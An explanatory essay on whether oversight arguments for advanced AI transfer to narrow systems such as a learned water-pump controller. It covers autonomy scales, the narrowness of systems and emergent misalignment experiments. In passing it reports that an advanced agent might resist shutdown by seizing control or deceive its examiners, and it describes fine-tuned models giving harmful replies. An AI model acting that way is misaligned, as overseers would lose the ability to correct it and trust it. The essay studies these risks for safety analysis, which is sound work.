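# Do oversight arguments for advanced AI apply to narrow autonomous systems?

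## The question and the argument behind it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is any arrangement that lets people check, correct or stop an AI system before, during or after it acts. Some governments already require it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, to reduce the risks that remain despite technical safeguards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a general framework for oversight, written partly in response.

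Several authors make a stronger claim about advanced AI. They argue that a general system that could outperform people across many kinds of work would be unsafe unless people kept special means of checking and stopping it, because the ordinary means would fail. Engineers are also developing machine-learning software for cooling plant, pumps and parts of power grids. Each system does a single job with little human attention. It is easier to work out whether the stronger claim also applies to these systems by looking at a particular machine.

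### A controller for a town's water pumps

Suppose a town lets a learned controller schedule its water pumps. The pumps fill storage tanks that supply the town, and because the tanks hold a reserve, the pumps can run when electricity is cheap rather than whenever people open their taps. The amount of money involved is large enough to matter. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* that water systems use roughly 30 to 40 per cent of a municipality's electricity, and that pumping accounts for up to 80 per cent of the energy those systems consume.

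Every half-hour the controller receives the tank levels, the water pressure at selected pipe junctions, a forecast of demand and the price of electricity. It then switches each pump on or off. Its objective is to minimise the day's total of

electricity price × energy used by the pumps

while keeping the pressure at every monitored junction above a fixed minimum. Nobody approves each action.

The problem is hard because each choice affects later ones. The water in a tank at the end of a half-hour is what it held at the start, plus what the pumps delivered, minus what the town used, and the controller must rely on forecasts of demand and prices. Letting the tanks run low until electricity is cheap saves money but could leave too little water to fight a fire. Yang and colleagues warn that learned controllers lack worst-case guarantees, especially in conditions unlike their training data.

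"Learned" here means that a reinforcement-learning algorithm, rather than an engineer, works out the switching rules. The algorithm tries out settings, usually in simulation, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the settings that score well. Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues (2025), in *Gym4ReaL*, built a simulated town network of this kind, in which a controller for P pumps picks one of 2<sup>P</sup> on-off combinations at each step. Over 20 test runs, their learned controller kept the simulated town better supplied than the network's default rules did, though they caution that good results in simulation do not guarantee the same on real pipes. Their controller's score rewarded meeting demand and avoiding tank overflow, and did not include electricity cost. The sensors and switches of the town's controller are based on their simulation, and its use of prices is based on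 Yang and colleagues' work.

### Oversight, supervision, autonomy, authority

Much of the oversight of this controller happens when nobody is watching it run. An engineer sets the minimum pressure before the system goes live. An analyst reads a month of logs and decides to retrain it. The control room can return the pumps to the old rules. Gaube and colleagues sort such work into three layers. In the real-time layer, people watch and override single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers track aggregate performance and redesign or retrain the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual duties.

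Supervision is the part of oversight in which a person watches or approves a system while it operates. At the water company, the operator at the screen does this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a human reviewer needs for the review to be meaningful: usable evidence, time to assess it, the power to intervene and a way of changing the outcome. Without these, approval is largely a formality. For example, an operator may see a pump start at two in the morning without seeing the price forecast behind the decision. The operator can switch the pump off, but has little evidence for deciding whether to do so.

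The literature uses these words differently. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) divides "supervision" into control, which operates before or during deployment to prevent failures, and oversight, which reviews afterwards or works through policy and governance. This division is useful for lawyers and auditors who must say which duty a rule imposes. For the pumps, the wider sense of "oversight" is more useful because it covers both the log review and the off switch, which the town uses to keep authority over its controller.

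Autonomy is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions without a person's approval, and engineers have developed several scales for it. Water technology already covers a fair part of the range. The method in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) gives operators recommendations. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a "digital twin", a software copy of a water purification system, that tracks energy prices and updates the real system's settings at least every hour. According to WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, a start-up called RLCore now sells a reinforcement-learning product that adjusts chemical dosing, pumps and air blowers by itself, though operators can still take over by hand. Its chief executive, Ganesh Rao, explained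 the manual control by saying "we don't think the world is ready for a completely autonomous AI algorithm". He gave the example of a football game that will increase the load that night, which an operator would know about but the software would have no information on. Although a vendor's account is weak evidence of how well a product works, it is decent evidence that utilities can buy a controller that acts without approval.

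A system's authority is the set of things in the world that it is both permitted and able to change. The town's controller has authority only over the pump switches. It cannot dose chlorine, open valves or alter its own alarms. Autonomy can vary independently of authority. The town could let the controller operate one pump without approval, or give it control of fifty pumps but require a person to sign off on every action. Both autonomy and authority are distinct from capability. In testimony to the US Senate that Manheim and Homewood cite, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio listed an AI's "scope of actions" separately from its raw intellectual power. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) treats the degree of agency as a design choice, so an operator could limit even a very capable system to a low level of agency in a sensitive setting.

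### The argument for special oversight of advanced AI

Writers on advanced AI tend to make the case for special oversight in pieces. Assembled, it has four premises:

1. Supervisors cannot judge the system's actions.
2. The system's objective differs from what people want.
3. People cannot reliably correct or stop it.
4. Its failures are too large to learn from by trial and error.

The research field of scalable oversight addresses the difficulty of judging. Bowman and colleagues (2022) define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires, a definition repeated in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) shows why this problem threatens current practice. Developers train chatbots partly by having people rate the outputs, which works because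 people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. The ratings become less useful when the work is too advanced for the raters to judge. One proposed remedy is debate, in which a second system, often a copy of the first, attacks an answer and a person judges which side made the stronger case. *Comprehension Audits* reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using such protocols in production, though laboratories do not publish everything they do.

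On objectives, Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early organisation in the field. The institute holds that a system whose assigned goals do not fully capture what people want will probably end up with incentives that conflict catastrophically with their wishes. The supporting evidence is of reward misspecification, in which the designer's score rewards the wrong thing, and goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns a goal that matched the score in training but differs from it in other settings. Researchers have produced both in ordinary reinforcement-learning systems, the family of methods that also trains the pump controller, but the claim that such failures would be catastrophic is an extrapolation.

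The claim that people will be unable to correct or stop the system rests more on theory. *The Oversight Game* (2025), following the International AI Safety Report, defines control as the ability to oversee a system and adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) argues that an advanced agent might deprive people of that ability, because seizing control of its surroundings is often the best strategy for reaching its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the underlying idea instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same means, such as gathering resources, which a system cannot do once it is switched off. The argument applies only to an agent that plans over long horizons and can represent the people who might interrupt it.

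Most technologies became safe because engineers studied accidents to find faults they had failed to foresee. Under the last premise, this method would not work for advanced agents. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* argues that even testing such an agent in a real environment could do irreversible harm, after which nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

Together, the premises are meant to show that ordinary testing and monitoring will not suffice for advanced AI. Testing requires an adequate specification and an examiner who can tell good results from bad ones, and monitoring helps only if someone can act on an alarm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report a further worry that behavioural evidence alone cannot give the required assurance, because a capable system might deceive its examiners. This worry motivates the interest in reading a model's internal computations. Mitchell and colleagues,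 whom Manheim and Homewood cite, go further and hold that nobody should build fully autonomous general systems.

The premises also depend on one another. A wrong objective does limited damage if people notice its effects and can switch the system off, and a system that nobody fully understands is tolerable if its worst failure would do little harm. An opponent of the argument therefore need not refute all four premises, but a defender who applies it to a new system has to check each one.

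### How to tell whether the argument transfers

An argument transfers to a new kind of system if its premises are still true of that system. A yes-or-no check of each premise is too crude, because a premise can be true of two systems for unrelated reasons. Manheim and Homewood mention the low-level automation of fuel-injector pumps, which works too quickly for any person to oversee. No supervisor can judge each injection, so in a sense the premise about judgement holds, but only because of the pump's speed. An engineer with a recording and a few hours could tell whether the pump had worked correctly. Designers deal with the difficulty by fixing limits in advance and enforcing them in software, and staging a debate between two such systems would not help.

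The better procedure is to find the property that makes each premise true of advanced AI, and then check whether the narrow system has that property.

| Premise | Property that makes it true of advanced AI | What to ask about the pump controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisors cannot judge its actions | It outperforms them at the skills the task needs | Could a water engineer with time and data tell a good schedule from a bad one? |
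| Its objective differs from what people want | Its goal omits things people value, and it pursues that goal in situations nobody foresaw | What does the utility want besides low cost and adequate pressure? |
| People cannot reliably correct or stop it | It can represent correction as an obstacle and plan around it | Does it have any model of its operators, or any means of acting against them? |
| Its failures are too large to learn from | One failure may be irreversible | How far does a bad night spread, and how quickly can the town recover? |

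Each of these questions takes work to answer, even for pumps. The utility, for example, wants more than low cost and adequate pressure. *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022), which released three years of minute-by-minute data from a real facility under human control, adds two requirements. The schedule should not switch pumps so often that it wears them out, and it should keep water moving through the tanks to maintain its quality. A controller could meet its pressure minimum every half-hour of the year and still fail both requirements.

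Manheim and Homewood's remedy of fixed limits can work without human monitoring only if the designers have formalised every relevant scenario. It fails when the context changes or the system's scope of action is unbounded. How far a controller meets these conditions depends on whether it is narrow in its task or in its capabilities, since a broadly capable language model could do the same job as a small network trained only on pumps.

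A "no" in the table removes one reason for one kind of oversight, but it does not clear the controller for unattended use. Pumps can still burn out, and water authorities worried about that long before anyone wrote about advanced AI.

### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

People have different expectations about whether oversight arguments for advanced AI apply to narrow autonomous systems, depending largely on whether they see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering. Safety engineering is the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and reduces the risk.

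Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for continuity between AI safety and established safety engineering, based on a systematic review of 383 papers. They sorted the risks in those papers into eight types. Noisy data and outliers formed the largest group, and undesirable behaviour, which includes work on agents that resist correction and on existential risk, formed the smallest. They argue that the larger groups closely resemble the reliability problems that engineers in aviation and nuclear power have handled for decades, and they want AI safety to draw on that experience without dismissing the extreme risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that Bengio chaired, also recommends techniques from safety engineering for general-purpose AI. It notes that accidents can have more complex causes than a broken component or a chain of failures.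 On that view, a badly chosen objective is a familiar kind of design error. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) criticises the Report itself, using the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that technical AI safety still has much to learn from safety engineering.

A count of papers can show what researchers work on, but not that the rare topics are unimportant. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's sample underrepresents writing on advanced AI because they searched mainly peer-reviewed work up to November 2023 and left out the online forums where much of that writing appears, a limitation they acknowledge. They also excluded papers tied to one application with no wider lesson, which would remove many studies of pump control.

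Those who expect a break between engineering and advanced AI accept that engineering methods are useful but deny that they address the central danger. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that work on reward misspecification can count as hazard analysis, but they write that "no analogue exists in traditional safety engineering" for the harms that autonomous, agentic AI might cause. They object to defining AI safety as engineering because, they argue, this would exclude much research on governance and theoretical work on whether intelligent agents have reason to harm people. They also reject restricting the field to people who study only future catastrophes.

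The case for a break is strongest where the hazard can respond to the safeguard. Most of reliability engineering assumes that it can't, since scheduling an inspection doesn't make a worn bearing fail sooner. But an agent that can model its inspectors might behave well only while they are watching. Safety engineers can reply that security engineers already plan for attackers who adapt, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh count research on adversarial attacks among the continuities. Those who argue for a break can answer that these attackers are people outside the system, trying to get in.

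## What makes a system narrow

A town could give its pumps to a small neural network that has learned only from pump data, or to a large language model, the kind of text-trained system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Either one would do nothing all day but switch pumps, and people might reasonably call either one narrow AI. But "narrow" can refer to four properties of a system, and the language model has only some of them:

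- Competence: the system can do only one kind of task well.
- Actions: it can change only a few things in the world, so its authority is limited.
- Objective: few outcomes count towards its goal.
- Model of the world: it represents only a small part of the world when it predicts what will happen next.

A fully narrow system stays within one domain on all four counts. A general model in a narrow job is a broadly capable model deployed to do one task in one domain.

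### Three systems compared

| | Cooling controller | Superhuman Go program | Language model running the pumps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competence | One kind of cooling plant | The game of Go | Writing, programming, planning and much else |
| Actions | Plant settings | Legal moves on a board | Pump switches, if engineers block everything else |
| Objective | Low energy use within temperature limits | Winning | Cheap pumping, by instruction, plus whatever tendencies training left behind |
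| Model of the world | Temperatures, heat loads, weather | Board positions | Much of what people have written about, including pump operators |

The Go program is narrow on every row even though it usually beats the best human players, so a system can be highly skilled without being broad. A cooling controller, such as the one Google has used in its data centres, is just as narrow, but its few actions control physical equipment. Its mistakes can therefore cause servers to fail, whereas losing a game of Go harms nobody.

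A language model that controls pumps can be narrow in some respects and broad in others. Engineers can limit its actions with software that accepts one on-off setting per pump and discards any other output. They can also write a narrow objective into its instructions. Neither step removes what the model learned in training, so its competence and its model of the world stay broad.

Systems are often narrow in one respect and broad in another. A backup script with an administrator's password has almost no competence but very broad authority. A self-driving car does one job, but it has to predict what pedestrians and other drivers will do, so its model of the world includes people who react to it.

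The four kinds of narrowness also protect against different things. Limited actions cap the damage a system can do directly. A limited model of the world makes it hard for a system to plan around its operators, since it cannot represent them. Limited competence keeps a system from finding ways outside its domain to reach its goal, but people may still be unable to judge its work, as the Go program shows. With a narrow objective, a controller has no goals beyond the pumps, but the fewer outcomes its objective counts, the more likely it is to leave out something the town values.

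### How published schemes measure breadth

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by performance and generality. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. A "competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. A system is also either narrow, meaning it does a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, or general, meaning it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper rates Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as exceptional and its successor AlphaZero as superhuman, and classes both as narrow.

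In this scheme, the language models of 2023 are both "emerging" general systems and "competent" narrow systems for a subset of tasks, such as short essays and simple code. A utility that tested a language model only on pump schedules could therefore give it a respectable narrow rating, which would be accurate for that task but misleading as a description of the whole model. Morris and colleagues make it a principle to rate what a system has the potential to do, whether or not anyone deploys it that way, so a general model is still general when a utility uses it only for pump schedules.

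*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme with making generality an explicit axis, but finds that the step from human percentiles to levels needs further specification. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that a two-way split hides degrees of generality. They grade agents from 0 to 5 on four scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes the same objection in comparing the two schemes.

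Autonomy rises as a system needs less direction from a person. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and on what kind of environment it is. The environment may be simulated, physical, or "mediated", meaning that people have to carry out what the system proposes. Goal complexity runs from directly pursuing one goal to generating its own goals. Generality runs from a single speciality, such as one game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

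| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Pump controller (inferred) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Language model running the pumps (inferred) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The first three rows are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own. The last two apply their definitions to the town's pumps, and another reader might set a score one level higher or lower. Both pump systems act without approval while operators can take over, which fits level 4 for autonomy. Both have a constrained effect on a physical environment, which is level 3 for efficacy. Those two scores depend on the job, so they are the same for both systems. The other two depend on the model. The small controller pursues a single goal through a long sequence of actions,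 whereas the language model could break a complicated goal into parts and work in several unrelated fields, though running the pumps requires neither.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that one model's profile can vary greatly with the tools and surroundings its developers give it. Connecting the language model to the utility's email system would raise its efficacy without changing the model's parameters. The small controller would gain nothing from the same connection, because it could not write an email.

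Neither scheme rates a system's model of the world separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention it under goal complexity, which can rise when outside information lets an agent update that model. Morris and colleagues come closer by including the ability to model other people's minds among the skills a general system should have. This gap matters to a utility because it can't tell from a generality score whether its controller can represent the person who might switch the controller off.

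### The case that narrowness protects

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) gives the most developed argument for building advanced AI out of limited parts. Earlier writers had mostly pictured a superintelligence as a single mind-like agent pursuing its own goals. Drexler instead proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", in which developers automate one task after another, including developing new services, until the services together can do anything a general intelligence could. Some of these services may be agents, but no single agent has to run the whole system.

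Each service is bounded in that it has a particular task and its developers can restrict the information and resources that reach it. Drexler also argues that optimising a system hard for a bounded task constrains it, contrary to the common worry that more optimisation always means more danger. In the small pump network, for example, any capacity devoted to something other than pumps would tend to lower the network's score in training, so training tends to remove it.

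Drexler thinks some bounds are unnecessary. He holds that a system can stick to its task while knowing a great deal about the world. For example, machine translation software learns from text on every subject, which improves its translations, but it still only translates. If he is right, a language model could be a good pump service despite its broad knowledge. He accepts that services bring "ample risks", including their use by bad actors, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour among them need further study.

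Aguirre (2025), a physicist who wants governments to prevent anyone from building full AGI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A system that lacks one of the three is easier to manage. AlphaGo, for example, is capable but narrow, and a bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor especially capable.

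He trusts narrow systems because he considers their scope and behaviour predictable, like those of ordinary software, even when their results are not. A chess program may make moves that no person could foresee, but it will only play chess. With a general system, the scope, behaviour and results can all surprise people. He argues that language models are general systems, even though they are trained only to predict words, because predicting text well takes so many different abilities.

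Aguirre would write this into law. Developers of systems with all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning liable for harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. Ordinary fault-based rules would cover systems that lacked one of the properties, or whose developer could guarantee that one of them was manageable. A self-driving car, being narrow and autonomous, would stay under existing regulation, and the pump controller would presumably be treated the same way. The language model would have a weaker claim to that treatment, because its developers would need to show that its breadth could not matter in the job. Aguirre wants guarantees on scope to consist of a probability and a reason to believe it.

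This account works well for the risk it addresses, that people lose control of AI altogether, but it is little help in judging whether a controller could cut off a town's water. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give their highest efficacy score to systems with comprehensive control over physical environments, including controllers of critical infrastructure, and say that these systems warrant the most rigorous oversight. An infrastructure controller might have no general ability. In a footnote, Aguirre similarly suggests that an expert AI for virology should face closer regulation even if it is narrow and passive. So a narrow system can need strict oversight because of what it is connected to, even if the argument about loss of control doesn't apply to it.

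### Why buyers might choose broader systems anyway

People may not keep choosing narrow systems, even if they are safer. The best-known argument for this is a reply to Holden Karnofsky, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates the best action and displays it, whereas an agent also carries it out. Karnofsky thought developers could usually keep the calculation and leave out the execution.

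The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that using AI only as a tool, with a human checking its decisions, is unstable. He reasons that when one step in a process gets faster, the remaining steps limit the overall speed. If a human check takes up half the time of each trading decision, even infinitely fast software can only double the speed of trading, and a firm that drops the check will beat one that keeps it. He adds that agents will also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to gather and which experiments to run learns more from the same effort. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories are making their systems agentic because it makes business sense.

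The argument about speed has little force for pumps, because the controller decides only once every half-hour and an operator could approve a schedule in a minute or two. The pressure to remove the operator comes from wages instead, since somebody would have to be there for all 48 decisions a day. Gwern's argument about learning would favour a controller that tries unfamiliar settings on the live network, which a town has an obvious reason to refuse. He concedes that regulation, fear of rare disasters and worries about correlated failures may slow the adoption of agents, and all three apply strongly to utilities.

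Gwern explains why buyers will want autonomy, but this does not show that they will want *general* agents instead of narrow systems. The small pump controller is already autonomous without any general ability. To conclude that buyers will want general agents, one has to add that a single broad model is cheaper or better than a specialist for each job. That may be true for a small utility that cannot afford to build and maintain its own controller. But Aguirre reports that companies are turning to smaller, specialised models because large ones are expensive to run. Drexler doubts that there is any pressure towards general agents, arguing that they offer no compelling value over a collection of services.

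Aguirre admits a weakness in his own position here. Pushing hard on autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to raise the other two, and he thinks it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A utility that starts by using a general model as an adviser faces roughly this problem.

### Does narrow training make a general model narrow?

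Suppose the utility fine-tunes a language model on years of pump schedules. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. One might expect the resulting model to specialise in pumps.

Experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025) count against this. As *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, they took models already trained to behave well and fine-tuned them on coding examples in which the assistant's answers contained security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and harmful replies to general questions. The effect, which Betley and colleagues named "emergent misalignment", was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

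The experiment had two controls. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code presented as educational material. The educational control is more revealing because the code still had flaws, but the apparent reason for writing it was different. Flawed code alone was evidently not enough to change the models' general behaviour.

A later paper, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), measured the effect in a model trained on 3,000 questions about money with subtly reckless answers, such as advice to put emergency savings into volatile assets. The researchers asked the model 56 open-ended questions. One copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted human values, and another scored it for coherence. The researchers discarded answers with a coherence score below 50, to avoid counting a broken model as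 a malicious one, and treated refusals as fully aligned. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 16.67 and 35 per cent across models and training domains, while fine-tuning on well-behaved examples rarely produced misaligned answers.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI with other datasets, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. To look for a cause, they used a method that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features, and found several that correspond to a "misaligned persona". One, which they call a toxic persona, controlled the effect most strongly. On this explanation, bad examples in one field strengthen a general character that the model had already learned, which then shows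 up in other fields. Training on a few hundred benign examples restored good behaviour.

Studies disagree about how reliably the effect appears. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work that replicated it across several model sizes and families, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists demonstrations in the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In that study, models learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and kept over 90 per cent of the task performance. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found it brittle and very sensitive to minor properties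 of the training data, and suggests that it may partly reflect quirks of the datasets and scoring. The studies use different data and different standards for counting a model as misaligned, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Together, they suggest that the effect is real but not inevitable.

The dispute matters less than it seems to for the question of narrowness, because all these experiments rely on a fine-tuned model giving coherent replies to questions outside its training task. If fine-tuning had made the models narrow, they could not have given those replies. Even the models in *Overtrained* that stayed well behaved could answer questions on other subjects. A network trained only on pump data could not answer such questions, so these experiments cannot be run on it.

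Fine-tuning adjusts a model that already has broad abilities, and it uses the same internal machinery that produces the rest of the model's behaviour. It can therefore leave those abilities in place and change behaviour in fields the trainer never considered. Drexler claims that a system can know a lot and still keep to its task. Translation software shows that this is possible, but the fine-tuning experiments show that a developer can't assume a system will keep to its task just because its last round of training covered only that task.

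A utility shouldn't conclude that its pump model will turn malicious. Sound schedules resemble the benign training data, which rarely caused trouble, and pumping differs somewhat from code and financial advice. If the software accepts only pump settings, a toxic reply can't get through. But the settings themselves still come from the general model, so good results on ordinary schedules are weaker evidence of how it will behave in an unusual week than they would be if it had been trained only on pump data.

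### Advice and direct control in utilities

A utility can use a general model as an adviser or as a controller. An adviser might search manuals, summarise alarms or propose tomorrow's pump schedule, but an operator decides whether to act on its output. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's terms, the adviser works in a mediated environment. A controller has a live connection to the equipment, so its outputs take effect without a person carrying them out.

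It is uncertain how far general models had gone in either role by late 2026. RLCore's autonomous product relies on reinforcement learning, so its release does not show that a language model is running a live plant. Showing that would require a named site, a description of what the model can change, and an account of whether anyone approves its actions. An announcement that a control room has adopted an AI assistant does not provide this information.

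Turning an adviser into a controller can be a small technical step, since engineers can connect the model to the switches without changing it. But its record as an adviser is weaker evidence of how it will perform alone. A year of good advice reflects the work of both the model and its operators, who may have ignored its poor suggestions.

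## Levels of autonomy

An adviser and a controller are two points on a longer range, and engineers have been numbering the steps between them since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people direct underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their ten-level scale describes how much of such a job a computer takes over. Later writers usually quote it in roughly this form:

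1. The computer offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

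Up to level 4, a person works the switches. At level 5 the computer acts only if that person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless they object. If a pump operator has fallen asleep, the pumps therefore stay as they are at level 5 and change at level 6. Neither outcome is necessarily safe, since a tank can drain because nobody started a pump. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting for approval or objections, and the levels differ mainly in what the person learns about it afterwards.

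*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. An advisory pump controller, for example, may read every sensor and forecast demand without human help but be unable to start a pump. The model is meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far. The paper also argues that automation changes people's work and does not simply replace it. An operator who no longer chooses the pump settings has to judge the software's choices, which is a different skill.

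Transport has its own scales of autonomy. For cars, the levels set by SAE International, an engineering standards body, depend largely on who must respond when something goes wrong. At levels 0 to 2, a human drives or watches constantly. A level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions, but the driver must take over on request. A level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop without the driver, but it works only within set conditions, such as one mapped city. Level 5 removes that restriction. Urban railways use grades of automation, which describe what staff on the train still do. At grade 0, the driver has no automatic protection. Grade 1 adds equipment that can stop the train if the driver passes a red signal. At grade 2, the train runs itself between stations with a driver in the cab. A grade 3 train needs only an attendant on board, and a grade 4 train needs no staff on board, although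 a control room still monitors the line.

The newest of these scales is for AI agents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the role left to the user:

- Operator: the user plans and decides, and the agent helps on demand.
- Collaborator: both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over the agent's work.
- Consultant: the agent leads, and the user supplies preferences and expertise.
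- Approver: the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
- Observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, but can't otherwise influence the work.

"Consultant" means nearly opposite things on two scales of autonomy. As *Defining AI Agents* sets out, Morris and colleagues describe the role of the AI, whereas Feng and colleagues describe the role of the user. An AI consultant in Morris's scheme works only when a person calls on it, but in Feng's scheme the agent runs the job and consults the person.

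Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. To measure it, they propose running an agent without help, then adding human involvement in stages until the agent reaches a required success rate. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's level. But this measure also depends on capability, because an agent that does the job badly without help could get the same low level as one designed to ask for it.

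### The pump controller at four settings

The town could run the same controller, software and pumps in at least four ways. Neither scale was written for pumps, so the levels in the table are inferred.

| Setting | What happens at two in the morning | Sheridan and Verplank level | Role in Feng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | The controller displays a schedule and the operator works the switches | 4 | Operator |
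| Approval | The controller prepares each change and makes it once the operator accepts | 5 | Operator |
| Supervised operation | The controller switches the pumps and reports each change to an operator on shift, who can override it. It needs consent to let a tank fall below a set level | 7, or 5 for the low tank | Approver |
| Unattended operation | The controller switches the pumps with nobody on shift. Staff read the logs monthly, and a separate tank alarm rings an engineer at home | 8 | Observer |

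A person who approves every change is an "operator" on the five-role scale, because an "approver" handles only the exceptions. Supervised operation also fits the scale imperfectly, because the town's operator can take over the pumps by hand at any time, a power the scale associates with the much lower "collaborator" level.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and regulators often use a coarser set of terms, which *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) defines for critical infrastructure. With a human in the loop, the system can't proceed until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it proceeds while a person monitors it and can interrupt. With a human out of the loop, it runs without routine intervention, within safety constraints and with a fallback that designers set beforehand. The table's first two settings therefore have a human in the loop, supervised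 operation mostly has a human on the loop, and unattended operation has the human out of the loop.

A "human in command" sets the goals, limits and escalation rules. In a town's water system, the engineer who chooses the minimum pressure is in command, even if nobody watches the pumps at night. A utility can combine different modes of oversight. Sharma and Pursiainen suggest a human on the loop for steady operation, human approval for restoring service after a failure, and human command in a crisis that nobody planned for.

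A person in the loop may not control anything, because approval can be a formality. Manheim and Homewood's distinction between control and oversight helps clarify what a given person contributes. Control prevents failures, and it requires either limits set in advance or a person who can judge and act in real time. Oversight, in their narrower sense, detects failures, remedies them or creates incentives to avoid future ones. For the pumps, a block on emptying the tank is control, and the monthly log review is oversight.

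An alarm falls between control and oversight. Manheim and Homewood class anomaly detection as preventive oversight, but note that all preventive oversight depends on control. For example, an alarm that wakes an engineer prevents harm only if the engineer can then act, such as by starting a pump. The classification can also depend on where managers draw the system's boundary. If an inspector rejects faulty goods from an automated production line, one manager may call the inspector part of the line's control system, and another may call the inspection separate oversight of the line. Manheim and Homewood accept either description, provided the organisation documents the inspector's purpose and how the inspection achieves it.

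### What the levels leave out

A system's level of autonomy indicates little about how much damage it could do. A controller that runs a park fountain and one that opens breakers on a regional grid could both be at level 7, but they differ in their authority and in the severity of the harm an error could cause.

Feng and colleagues treat part of this separately as "agency", which in their scheme depends on an agent's tools. In their example, an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. They also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may run with a given set of tools in a given environment. If the town connected its controller to the chlorine pumps, the town would have to renew the certificate, even though the operator's role had not changed.

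A difference in level can also overstate the difference in risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that must first get a user to click "approve". If users approve readily, the two agents are about equally risky. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their five levels for agents that companies build internally and calls for more rigorous governance at each higher level. That rule makes sense when two systems have the same authority, but a utility that ranked its systems by autonomy alone could inspect the fountain more closely than the breakers.

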